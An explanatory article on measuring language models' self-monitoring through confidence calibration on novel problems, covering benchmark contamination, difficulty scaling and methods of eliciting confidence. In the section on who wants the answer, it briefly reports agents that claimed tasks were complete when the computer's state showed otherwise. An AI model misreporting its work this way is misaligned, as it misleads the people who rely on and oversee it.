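# Calibration on novel problems as a test of self-monitoring in language models

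## What the test asks of a model

A large language model learns from an enormous body of text to continue a passage word by word. Its wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones, so researchers often ask it to give the probability that each answer is correct. A model is well calibrated when these probabilities match the results, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A calibration test on novel problems uses questions whose answers, and any close variants, were absent from the model's training text. Some people take a good result as evidence that the model monitors its own competence and does more than repeat learned patterns.

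In a possible trial, the experimenter invents an operation, a # b, which means "double a, add b, then subtract 1". The model has to work out 3 # (4 # 2) and state, as a number from 0 to 1, how likely its answer is to be right. It answers 14, with a confidence of 0.7. This is correct, because 4 # 2 is 9 and 3 # 9 is 14, so the scorer writes a 1 beside the 0.7. If the model had ignored the brackets and worked from left to right, it would have answered 19, and the scorer would have written a 0.

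A single trial shows almost nothing, since a confidence of 0.7 is consistent with either a right or a wrong answer. The experimenter therefore runs hundreds of puzzles and makes them harder in steps, with three nested brackets, then six, then a second invented rule that applies only to odd numbers. Suppose the model solves 95% of the puzzles at the easiest level, then 70%, 40% and 10% at the harder levels. If its average confidence at the four levels is 0.9, 0.7, 0.45 and 0.15, its confidence has fallen with its accuracy. If the averages are 0.9, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, its confidence has barely dropped even though it fails much more often.

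Published experiments have models state their confidence as a number. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025), models attached a sentence such as "my confidence is 0.75" to each answer. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) asked for the number twice, once before the model tried the problem, with instructions not to compute anything yet (prospective confidence), and once after it had answered (retrospective confidence).

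### Doing a task and monitoring it

The test marks a model's answers right or wrong to measure its performance, and uses its confidence numbers to measure its self-monitoring, meaning its assessment of its own knowledge or likely success. Psychologists drew this distinction long before language models existed, and most of the later literature borrows it from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, a study of how people judge their own memory. They split the mind's work into an object-level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which holds a running model of how the task is going. In monitoring, information flows from the object-level to the meta-level. In control, the meta-level changes what the object-level does. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening to a telephone handset and control to talking into it.

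Koriat's *Metacognitive aspects of memory* (2007) gives the example of a student preparing for an exam. Reading the chapter and memorising it are object-level work. Noticing that they haven't learned a page is monitoring, and going back to reread it is control. People can monitor their learning badly. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which college students, as instructed, studied each item until they were sure they would recall it in the coming test. The students then recalled 49% of the items.

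Monitoring can also run without control. Nelson and Narens call such a mechanism "spylike" and give the example of a time traveller who may watch history but not affect it. The nine language models that Cao and colleagues examined look rather like this. Their stated confidence, both before and after solving, was higher on problems they got right, but they did not consistently reason for longer, or for less time, when their confidence was low. Cao and colleagues supplied the control with a program that used both confidence numbers after each attempt to decide whether to accept the answer or have the model try again. With this program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 48.3% to 56.9% on 1,859 problems. More attempts usually help, but a method that always made four attempts and combined them reached only 53.7%, while the confidence-guided program needed 2.4 attempts on average. The comparison is imperfect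 because each new attempt also included the model's short written reasons for its earlier doubts, but the gain would be hard to explain if the confidence numbers carried no information.

Across models, too, higher accuracy does not always come with better self-monitoring. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 questions and, after most answers, asked the model to keep or withdraw its answer. He measured how much more often each model withdrew wrong answers than right ones. GLM-5, the most accurate of the models he ranked, came ninth on that measure, and Claude Haiku 4.5, thirteenth for accuracy, came second. Cacioli calls the two rankings largely inverted, which seems too strong because GPT-5.4 nano came near the bottom of both. He also ran each model only once, and accurate models leave few errors to study. Claude Sonnet 4.6's most impressive result,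 a gap of 93 percentage points, comes from a set of 88 questions on which it made about two mistakes.

Cacioli's design has another problem, which helps explain why models are usually tested by having them state a probability. Keeping or withdrawing an answer is an act of control. Five of his models kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. He reads this as consistent with monitoring that doesn't influence control, but a model with no monitoring at all would behave the same way. When a model states a probability, it only has to assess its answer, not decide what to do about it.

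The test treats a model's stated confidence as behaviour to compare with an objective result, which is whether its answer was marked right or wrong. The test does not require the stated confidence to be an honest or accurate report of the model's internal state. Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about their own minds in the same way. They wrote that early astronomers used the telescope as a true view of the sky, and they likened their own approach to that of a student of optics, who examines the telescope itself to find out what it shows correctly and where it distorts.

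### Calibration and discrimination

The comparison can go well or badly in two separate respects. Calibration concerns the level of the numbers, whether 0.7 really means seven in ten. Discrimination concerns their order, whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the level. A model can have either without the other. Suppose two models each get half of their puzzles right:

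| | Confidence on right answers | Confidence on wrong answers | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.5 | perfect | none |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.8 | poor | perfect |

Model A's average confidence matches its accuracy, but its confidence ratings can't be used to identify which answers are wrong. Model B is far too confident, since none of the answers it rates at 0.8 are correct, but a user who knew this pattern could discard every answer rated below 0.85 and remove all the errors without losing any correct answers.

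Model A's perfect calibration may not reflect self-monitoring. The model could achieve it by knowing only that it gets about half of such puzzles right, without assessing any particular puzzle. This is one reason to raise the difficulty in steps. A model that always gives the same confidence can't be calibrated both at a level where its accuracy is 95% and at one where it is 10%.

Real models often fall between these extremes. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, a review comparing psychological and machine-learning research, use the older model GPT-3.5 as an example. On multiple-choice questions, its confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 77.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so it discriminated fairly well. It was also overconfident, since the same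 confidence values exceeded its actual accuracy. The researchers took these values from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options rather than asking it for a number.

Discrimination can also be coarser than it looks. Cao and colleagues found that when a model tried the same problem several times, its confidence barely changed between attempts and did not reliably identify the best one. Its confidence did separate problems the model tended to solve from those it tended to fail, which is useful but closer to judging the problem than judging the work.

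Psychologists and computer scientists use different terms for these ideas, which Steyvers and Peters explain. Psychologists call discrimination metacognitive sensitivity, relative accuracy or monitoring resolution. Both fields use the term calibration, which computer scientists usually summarise by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. Steyvers and Peters warn that most measures of discrimination shift with accuracy on the task. A newer model may therefore seem to monitor itself better simply because it solves more problems.

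"Self-monitoring" is a narrower and safer term than "metacognition", which psychologists use for monitoring and control together. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews how research on language models uses the word "metacognition" and finds no agreed definition. Some researchers mean an assessment of competence based on the model's internal representations, but many mean only that a model reviews and revises its output.

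### The diagnostic claim

The problems should be new because good calibration on familiar questions doesn't show whether a model monitors itself. Recall can supply both the answer and the tone of certainty that usually goes with it. The training text states many times that Canberra is the capital of Australia, nearly always without hedging. A model that only reproduces what it has read will give that answer and sound certain, and the certainty will be justified even though the model has checked nothing. Where the text hedges, as it might on the causes of a disputed historical event, the same model will hedge too.

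No text gives the value of 3 # (4 # 2) under a newly invented rule, or records how often this particular model solves such problems. Whether the model succeeds depends on what it does during its own attempt, such as whether it respects the bracket and remembers the final subtraction. If its confidence still rises and falls with its accuracy from puzzle to puzzle, that confidence must reflect some information about its success. On the strongest version of the argument, this information can only have come from the model itself, so something in the model must register how well it is doing.

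The diagnostic claim requires only that the model have some internal state that varies with its chance of success and affects the number it gives. The model need not be aware of anything, and the way it registers its chance of success need not resemble the human process. Steyvers and Peters point out that many researchers trace human confidence to a second-order representation, a separate re-evaluation of the mental states that produced the answer, and that language models may form no such representation unless prompted to. The diagnostic claim could still be true if they don't.

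Critics dispute the claim, chiefly the step from "not from memory" to "from the system itself". Experiments have not settled the matter either. According to Steyvers and Peters, some studies conclude that language models lack essential metacognitive abilities, while others find that models can distinguish problems they can solve from those they may fail. They attribute part of the disagreement to method, because research groups often measure different quantities under the name "confidence".

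### Who wants the answer

Users have the most immediate interest in whether a model's confidence is reliable. A study led by Mark Steyvers found that people generally overestimate how accurate language models are (UC Irvine, 2025). It also found that people could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones less well than the model's own confidence would allow. Fluent prose contributes to the problem, and Steyvers and Peters note that users take a longer answer for a more confident one even when the model's internal confidence has not changed. They also suspect that the common practice of training models towards answers that human raters prefer rewards a confident manner, because raters tend to like it. A trustworthy confidence score beside the answer would be a better guide for users than tone. Users mainly need discrimination to decide which answers to check, but they also need calibration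 to decide whether a score of 0.9 is good enough to act on.

Developers want models that abstain. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinical system that should say "I don't know" when the evidence conflicts, when key information about the patient is missing, or when the question falls outside its scope, so that a clinician takes over. Such an abstention rule is only as reliable as the signal that triggers it. A reliable signal matters more when models act on their own over many steps. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write that such a system must be able to judge where its knowledge runs out, which facts need checking, how demanding a job will be and whether the job is done. They cite agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the computer system showed otherwise. Novelty matters because a deployed model will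 meet requests that no tester thought of. In the preprint of their review, Steyvers and Peters asked that models convey whether they are likely to cope with novel tasks, as well as whether a given answer is likely to be right.

A smaller group of researchers is interested in self-monitoring as evidence in the debates about machine introspection and consciousness. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, cites surveys in which 20 to 30% of users believed that language models are already sentient, but cautions that self-awareness is not necessarily sentience. Philosophers' higher-order theories link the two, since they hold that a mental state becomes conscious when another process in the same mind monitors it. Anyone who accepts such a theory will count self-monitoring as one indicator of consciousness among several, and van Duijn and colleagues currently rate the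 evidence for it in language models as weak and unreliable. *Searching for phenomenal consciousness in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a calibration experiment to test for this indicator, but concedes that the good calibration found so far might come entirely from outward cues.

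## Finding problems a model has not seen, and ranking them by difficulty

Testing self-monitoring through calibration requires new problems, because a model can do well on a partly familiar set without any self-monitoring. Suppose a model takes 100 puzzles, 40 of which were in its training text. It answers those 40 correctly from memory, each with a confidence of 0.95. It gets half of the other 60 right but gives them all a confidence of 0.5, because it can't tell which of those answers are right. This model looks well calibrated, and it also seems able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one in 57% of pairs, and the other pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 79%, well above the 50% expected by chance.

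### Degrees of novelty

A problem can be new in some respects and old in others. The invented operation a # b (double a, add b, subtract 1) gives an example of each degree:

| Degree of novelty | Example | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Same item | The training text contains "3 # (4 # 2) = 14" | Nothing |
| Reworded item | The training text contains the same sum in Chinese | Repeating a memorised string of words |
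| New item of a known type | The model has practised thousands of other # puzzles | Recalling this particular answer |
| New type | The model has never met the rule | Recalling a practised method for the rule |

Rewording a test question does not guarantee that it is new to a model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the developers of two open language models searched their training data for test questions and found Chinese translations of several problems from MATH-500, a set of mathematics questions. Some asked for a slightly different quantity, such as the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer. These problems shared almost no wording with the test but still taught the answer. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) found that models that handle both images and text also score higher on the original questions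 after training on paraphrases.

A new item of a known type rules out recall of the answer, but the model may have had a lot of practice with that type. In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests from the ARC Prize Foundation, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and the Foundation keeps the scoring tasks private. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on the third version, points out that a developer can still train for such tasks by having a model invent and solve similar ones, checking the solutions automatically and training on the reasoning, up to millions of times.

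The Foundation believes that something like this has happened, deliberately or not. When its staff gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of bare numbers, the model's reasoning described 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those colours match ARC's colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test's name. The model's training data evidently included ARC data, although this doesn't show how much that raised its score.

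Practice could affect confidence as well as accuracy. A model that has trained on many grid puzzles, with feedback on each attempt, might learn which kinds it usually gets wrong and lower its confidence on those without assessing its current attempt. A new type of problem removes most of that track record, but it can't remove all of it, because a model can only understand an invented rule made up of familiar words and operations.

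### Where new problems come from

One method is to write the problems after the model's training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems between 2 and 5 October 2026 and published the human solutions on 14 October. The best system solved nine of the ten. Forecasting questions give stronger assurance that the model has not seen the answer, since nobody knows it when the model replies.

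Even when a problem is new, work that helps solve it may already be published. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved one that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The person who wrote the problem had not known about the preprint.

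Testers can check for leaks by comparing a model's accuracy on problems from before and after its training cutoff. A sharp drop at the cutoff suggests that the older problems were in the training data, but the newer ones may simply be harder. Testing a second model with a later cutoff helps separate these explanations. If its accuracy drops at its own cutoff and not at the first model's, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop.

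Testers can also keep the problems private, though they still have to show them to the models. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes 120 private ARC-AGI-2 tasks from 120 "semi-private" ones, which have passed through companies' commercial servers and may have leaked there. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems and solutions, but Epoch AI holds back the rest, so a model's scores on the two shares can be compared for signs of a leak. On the hardest tier, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI holds and 55% of the 20 that it doesn't, the opposite of what a leak would produce. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of OpenAI's share and 42% of the rest. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. Since a 30-point gap on 48 problems can be due to chance, a comparison that small could detect only a very large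 leak.

A third method uses a program to change the numbers or wording of existing problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) starts from 100 grade-school word problems in the public set GSM8K. A program applies seven kinds of change to each, at up to five levels of severity, and a validity check discards faulty variants. This leaves thousands of altered problems, with accuracy on the 100 originals as the baseline.

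If a model solved 90 of 100 originals and 70 of 100 altered versions, the gap would be 20 points with a standard error of about 5.5 points (√(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/100) = 0.055), so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The model might have memorized the originals, but the changes might also have made the problems harder. A gap is stronger evidence of memorization when the change shouldn't affect difficulty, such as a new name for a character. Similar scores wouldn't prove that the problems were new to the model, because an altered version is still a problem of a known type. The Nemotron developers found a well-known travel puzzle in their training data with a distance of 50 metres instead of 500, and anyone who remembers the trick can solve both versions.

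Language models can write new problems too. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) presents such a system and checks its output by having models guess the multiple-choice options. A model that guesses an option word for word has probably seen the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed right much less often on the new problems than on three existing sets. They still guessed some, possibly because the options followed a pattern, so this check can mistake a new problem for one the model has seen.

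The most thorough way to make a problem new is to invent its rules. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small grid games in which the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. Its designers tested novelty by comparing the programs that solve the games. If one program can solve two games and is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too alike. The designers also ran random players for up to a million moves to make sure that nobody could pass the later levels by luck. The program comparison covers only games the designers have, so it can't detect a similar game in a model's training data.

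### Searching for leaks, and the SWE-bench audit

Developers usually look for leaked problems with an overlap search, which flags any training document that shares a run of, for example, ten consecutive words with a test question. This finds copies but misses translations, so the Nemotron developers had a judge assess suspicious samples. The judge found questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, whose answers appeared as intermediate steps in other problems. *DVD* (2026) calls leaks of reworded questions "variant contamination" and tests detection methods by planting rewritten questions in training data.

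Outsiders rarely have the training data, but they can question the model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit that did this. Companies widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, to compare their models. Each task comes from a fault report in one of 12 open-source Python projects, so both the report and the programmers' fix were on the public internet. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task and 15 turns to try to get three other models to reproduce them. All three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the fix, including its line numbers, when given only a task's identification number.

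The audit shows that exposure helped, but not how many of the 500 tasks had leaked. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting not specified in the task description, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI also found that many of the tasks were defective, which matters just as much for a confidence test. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and judged 59.4% of them defective, mostly because the tests rejected correct solutions. At least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are therefore defective. If a model solves such a task and states a confidence of 0.95, the scorer marks it wrong, so good self-monitoring looks like overconfidence. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which models'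 scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation because it estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too.

### Setting the difficulty

Difficulty rankings usually start from human judgement. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* defines its tiers by level of study, from undergraduate problems in Tier 1 to research mathematics in Tier 4. Within one subject, human ratings can predict model performance reasonably well. When Epoch AI compared models' results on competition problems with human difficulty ratings, around the time of GPT-5, public models solved over 95% of problems rated 5 or lower and did worse on those rated 6 or 7.

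Human difficulty ratings can be badly wrong for models when they compare different kinds of task. Each task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two untrained people, but Chollet and colleagues report that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. The contrast was sharper in July 2026, when OpenAI credited its model GPT-5.6 Sol with proving a longstanding mathematical conjecture, while the same model scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, whose games ordinary people can finish. The test program was partly responsible for the low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense long histories. A difficulty rating therefore applies to a problem under particular test conditions.

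The success rates of other models are a closer guide. The tester runs several models on every problem and ranks the problems by how many attempts succeed. Broken problems are the main danger, because no model can solve them and they collect at the hard end of the ranking. OpenAI's 138 tasks included so many defective ones because they were chosen from tasks a model kept failing. Models also differ in their strengths and tools. In a comparison of many runs on FrontierMath, Epoch AI found 14 problems that only ChatGPT Agent had solved, probably because it alone could search the web. A ranking based on the other models would have placed all 14 among the hardest problems.

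When a program generates the problems, the tester can set their difficulty by changing a number, such as the number of nested brackets, digits or reasoning steps. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) argue for a continuous scale of this sort because human ratings are subjective and model judges have their own biases. In their test, LifeEval, the model guesses a person's age at death, and the difficulty depends on how close the guess must be to count as correct.

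A number like this is exact and easy to change, but it is often visible in the puzzle. A puzzle with six brackets looks harder than one with two, so the model's confidence could fall with length alone. It helps to include puzzles of equal length that differ in difficulty. For example, if a second invented rule applies only to odd numbers, one puzzle might trigger it four times and another of the same length not at all. ARC-AGI-3 likewise avoids games that only scale up a single mechanism, and makes later levels harder by combining things the player learned earlier.

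### Levels that are too easy or too hard

Discrimination is a comparison between right and wrong answers, so a level needs both. With *n* problems and an accuracy of *p*, there are *np* right answers and *n*(1 − *p*) wrong ones, which makes *n*²*p*(1 − *p*) pairs to compare. For 100 problems:

| Accuracy | Right answers | Wrong answers | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 900 |
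| 98% | 98 | 2 | 196 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The third row is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 196 pairs involve one of the same two mistakes. Half of the result depends on the model's confidence in each mistake, which could happen to be low for one and high for the other.

Problems that are too hard cause the same trouble. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). The problems are about as new as possible, but two successes are too few to show whether a model is more confident when it is right. Problems this hard still have some use for testing calibration, since a model that assigns 0.8 confidence to every answer and gets none right is plainly overconfident.

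### How quickly hard problems become easy

Epoch AI added Tier 4 to FrontierMath in July 2025, when the three easier tiers were becoming less able to separate the best models. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems, often after weeks of work. Epoch AI suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of them for decades. The best score at launch was about 5% according to 量子位's Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), and 6.3% according to Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025), a difference of less than one problem. The next record in the table comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

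| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | corrected |

The whole rise took 14 months, and some of it came from repairs to the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Models may have been losing marks for correct answers to the faulty problems, so scores from before and after the repairs aren't strictly comparable. But scores rose from 83.0% to 97.6% on the corrected version alone.

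The rise may not be due to leaks either. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, told reporters that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. The cause hardly matters for a calibration test, because a score of 97.6% leaves too few wrong answers to measure discrimination. Epoch AI normally excludes the two public problems among the 43, so that score means roughly one wrong answer in 41.

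Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster. When it launched in March 2026, the leading models all scored below 1%. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its highest reasoning setting and 17.5% on its low setting. Both scores came from the standard conditions, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats as the fair comparison between companies. With a test program that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9%. The same games could therefore be hard, moderately hard or too easy to be useful for a single model, depending on the settings.

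### A usable set of problems

No published set is likely to stay in the useful range for long, so a tester does better with a generator that can produce new problems on demand. A reasonable specification would be:

| Feature | Specification |
|---|---|
| Size | 1,000 problems, 200 at each level |
| Levels | Five, with accuracy near 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% for the model under test |
| Variety | At least ten invented rule systems, with equal numbers of problems at every level |
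| Answers | A single value that the model must produce itself, checked by two independent programs |
| Date | Generated after the release of the model version under test, and used once |

Each level has 200 problems to limit the effect of chance on measured accuracy. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested models on 46 statistical puzzles they had written up themselves and 250 logic questions from a public set. They put the standard deviation of accuracy for a model that only guesses at 0.07 on the puzzles and 0.032 on the logic questions. With 200 problems, the standard deviation is at most 0.035, so a measured accuracy of 50% could reflect a true value from about 43% to 57%. Levels whose true accuracies are 20 points apart will therefore rarely be ranked in the wrong order by chance. The easiest level should still contain about 20 wrong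 answers and the hardest about 20 right ones, which is enough for a rough comparison.

The test uses ten rule systems because a model's results on problems from the same system tend to be right or wrong together. If a model misreads one rule, it may get all 100 problems built on that rule wrong, and the tester learns little more from them than from one problem. Requiring the model to produce its own answer keeps lucky guesses rare. With four answer options, a model could score 25% by guessing, which would make the 10% level impossible to achieve.

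To reach the target accuracies, the tester should first run a pilot with the same settings and different problems from the same generator, then adjust the number of steps at each level. Reusing the pilot problems would bias the result, because some of them would have been classed as hard only through bad luck in a single run. When checking that problems are new, the model's release date is a safer reference point than its stated cutoff, since later rounds of training can add newer text. Once a company's servers have processed the problems, they are semi-private at best, and the tester should use new ones for the next model, preferably with new rules.

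## Ways to obtain a model's confidence

The tester needs a confidence value for each of the model's answers to the new problems. The tester can ask the model for a number, read the probabilities it assigns to its words, count how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, measure its internal activity, or observe what it does when given a choice. These methods can give very different values for the same answer, so the test result may depend on which one the tester picks.

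### A stated number

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number, as in the trial with the # puzzle. This works with any model, including those available only through a company's servers. But the model produces the number the same way it produces any other text, so habits of wording can shape it as much as any assessment of the answer.

Language models tend to round their confidence ratings. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six models 3,136 questions on general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and common misconceptions, and had them rate their confidence after each answer. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible ratings. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68.4% of its answers a rating of 100, and 79% of those answers were right.

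Dai and Wang then changed the scale and kept the rest of the prompt the same. They summarised each result as an efficiency ratio, in which 1 means that the ratings capture all the available information about which answers are right. Here are two of the models:

| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0 to 20 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 0 to 50 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
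| 0 to 100 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 60 to 100 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 0 to 73 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 3 to 38 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

The scale from 0 to 20 gave the best results for all six models, and for a seventh that took only this part of the test. Among the scales that end at 100, the one starting at 60 gave the worst results, because the models kept choosing numbers near the top. Unusual ranges did not stop the models from rounding. On the scale from 0 to 73, 76.8% of GPT-5.2's ratings were multiples of five, although only 15 of the 74 numbers are. On the scale from 3 to 38, 21.2% of Qwen3-30B's ratings fell clearly outside the range.

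The evidence for rounding is strong, but the case for 0 to 20 is weaker than it looks in the table. An efficiency ratio normally divides a measure of the confidence ratings by a measure of performance on the task. Dai and Wang calculate both from the confidence ratings, so their ratio is hard to interpret. They also report a lower expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers. For GPT-5.2 on the general-knowledge questions, ECE falls from 0.082 on the long scale to 0.054 on the short one. When each group holds the same number of answers, the values are 0.051 and 0.048, so the advantage almost disappears. Some accuracy figures in the main results are also inconsistent with those in the breakdown by question set. Still, a scale from 0 to 20 takes no extra work, and models mostly use steps of five percentage points anyway.

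### The probability of the answer's tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the tester can see these probabilities, they can be used to measure the model's confidence without asking the model to report it. Suppose the model answers the puzzle 3 # (4 # 2) with "14", written as two tokens. If it gives "1" a probability of 0.9 and then "4" a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

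One way to obtain a model's confidence is to measure the probability it assigns to the characters of its answer. This is the probability that the model will write those characters, not that they are correct. If a model answers "14" but might also write "fourteen", it splits its probability between two forms of the same answer, so the value for "14" is too low. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter, but they let the model guess.

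Written reasoning causes the opposite error. Once a model has worked through the puzzle and concluded that the result is 14, the final answer only copies that conclusion, so the answer's probability will be close to 1 even if the reasoning was doubtful. In Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, models in thinking mode put nearly all their probability on one option.

Many testers can't use this method because companies generally don't release token probabilities for their best reasoning models (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Reasoning about Uncertainty*). The paper also notes that training on human ratings of answers tends to spoil the calibration of these probabilities, even when it was good before that training.

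### Agreement among repeated samples

A tester can also give the model the same problem several times, in separate sessions, with some randomness in its word choice (a temperature above zero). If seven of ten attempts give 14, the answer 14 gets a confidence of 0.7. The tester needs only the answers and a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. Ackerman used this method for three Claude models that didn't return token probabilities.

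For a one-token answer with no written reasoning, the share of repeated samples that give that answer is an estimate of its token probability. When the model writes out reasoning first, the two can differ a great deal, because the token probability is calculated after one line of reasoning, while repeated sampling covers many that might have reached different answers.

The method measures how consistently the model gives the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A model that misreads the # rule the same way every time will give the same wrong answer in all ten samples and get a confidence of 1. The share of samples that agree is also an imprecise measure when there are few samples. If the true share is 0.7, ten samples give a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/10) = 0.145, so a result of 0.6 or 0.8 would be unsurprising. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation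 that the method depends on. Pawitan and Holmes found that repeated runs at zero still gave different answers to about 1% of questions, which is too few to measure confidence.

### A probe on internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that learns to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right. The tester runs the model on, say, 800 problems, records the activations at the end of each answer, and marks each answer right or wrong. A simple probe then finds a weight for each number so that

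confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*)),

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. The tester applies the finished probe to problems that it did not learn from.

A probe can pick up information that never reaches the model's written reply, but it requires access to the model's internals. It also has an advantage over the model, because the tester has trained it on hundreds of marked answers. The probe can also learn a surface cue, such as the number of brackets in a problem. Training it on eight of the ten invented rule systems and testing it on the other two would catch some of these shortcuts, but it would miss the bracket cue if problems with more brackets are harder in all ten.

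Even a good probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested whether models use it by altering their activations. Strengthening the confidence signal made the models decline fewer questions, and suppressing it made them decline more. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the signal themselves.

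### Choices that reveal confidence

A tester can also infer confidence from what a model does. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points, and passing scores zero. A model that has a probability *p* of being right scores an average of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points by answering, so it should answer when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 0.5 when *k* is 1 and 0.8 when *k* is 4. A model that answers when *k* is 1 but passes when *k* is 4 has acted as if its confidence were between 0.5 and 0.8.

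The inference from a model's choice to its confidence fails if something else influenced whether it answered or passed. In *Nudgeability* (2026), adding a sentence that expressed confidence or doubt changed how often models handed a question over. Across 18 experiments with openly available models, the median difference in this rate between the two kinds of sentence was 20.6 percentage points. The decisions that changed were only weakly related to which questions the model could answer unaided. Without such sentences, the models' choices did carry some information about their competence, so the method has some use, but it requires a neutral prompt.

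### The Delegate Game

Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, presented at ICLR 2026, is the most thorough attempt to measure confidence through choices. He distrusts self-reports because models are trained on so much human writing about doubt and certainty that they can imitate it without any self-monitoring. He adapts his method from animal research in which a monkey, for example, can skip a trial when it is unsure.

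Ackerman first gave seventeen models, released between February 2024 and August 2025, an ordinary test to establish which questions each could answer. The questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions with short answers. He also made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA to separate the effect of subject from the effect of format.

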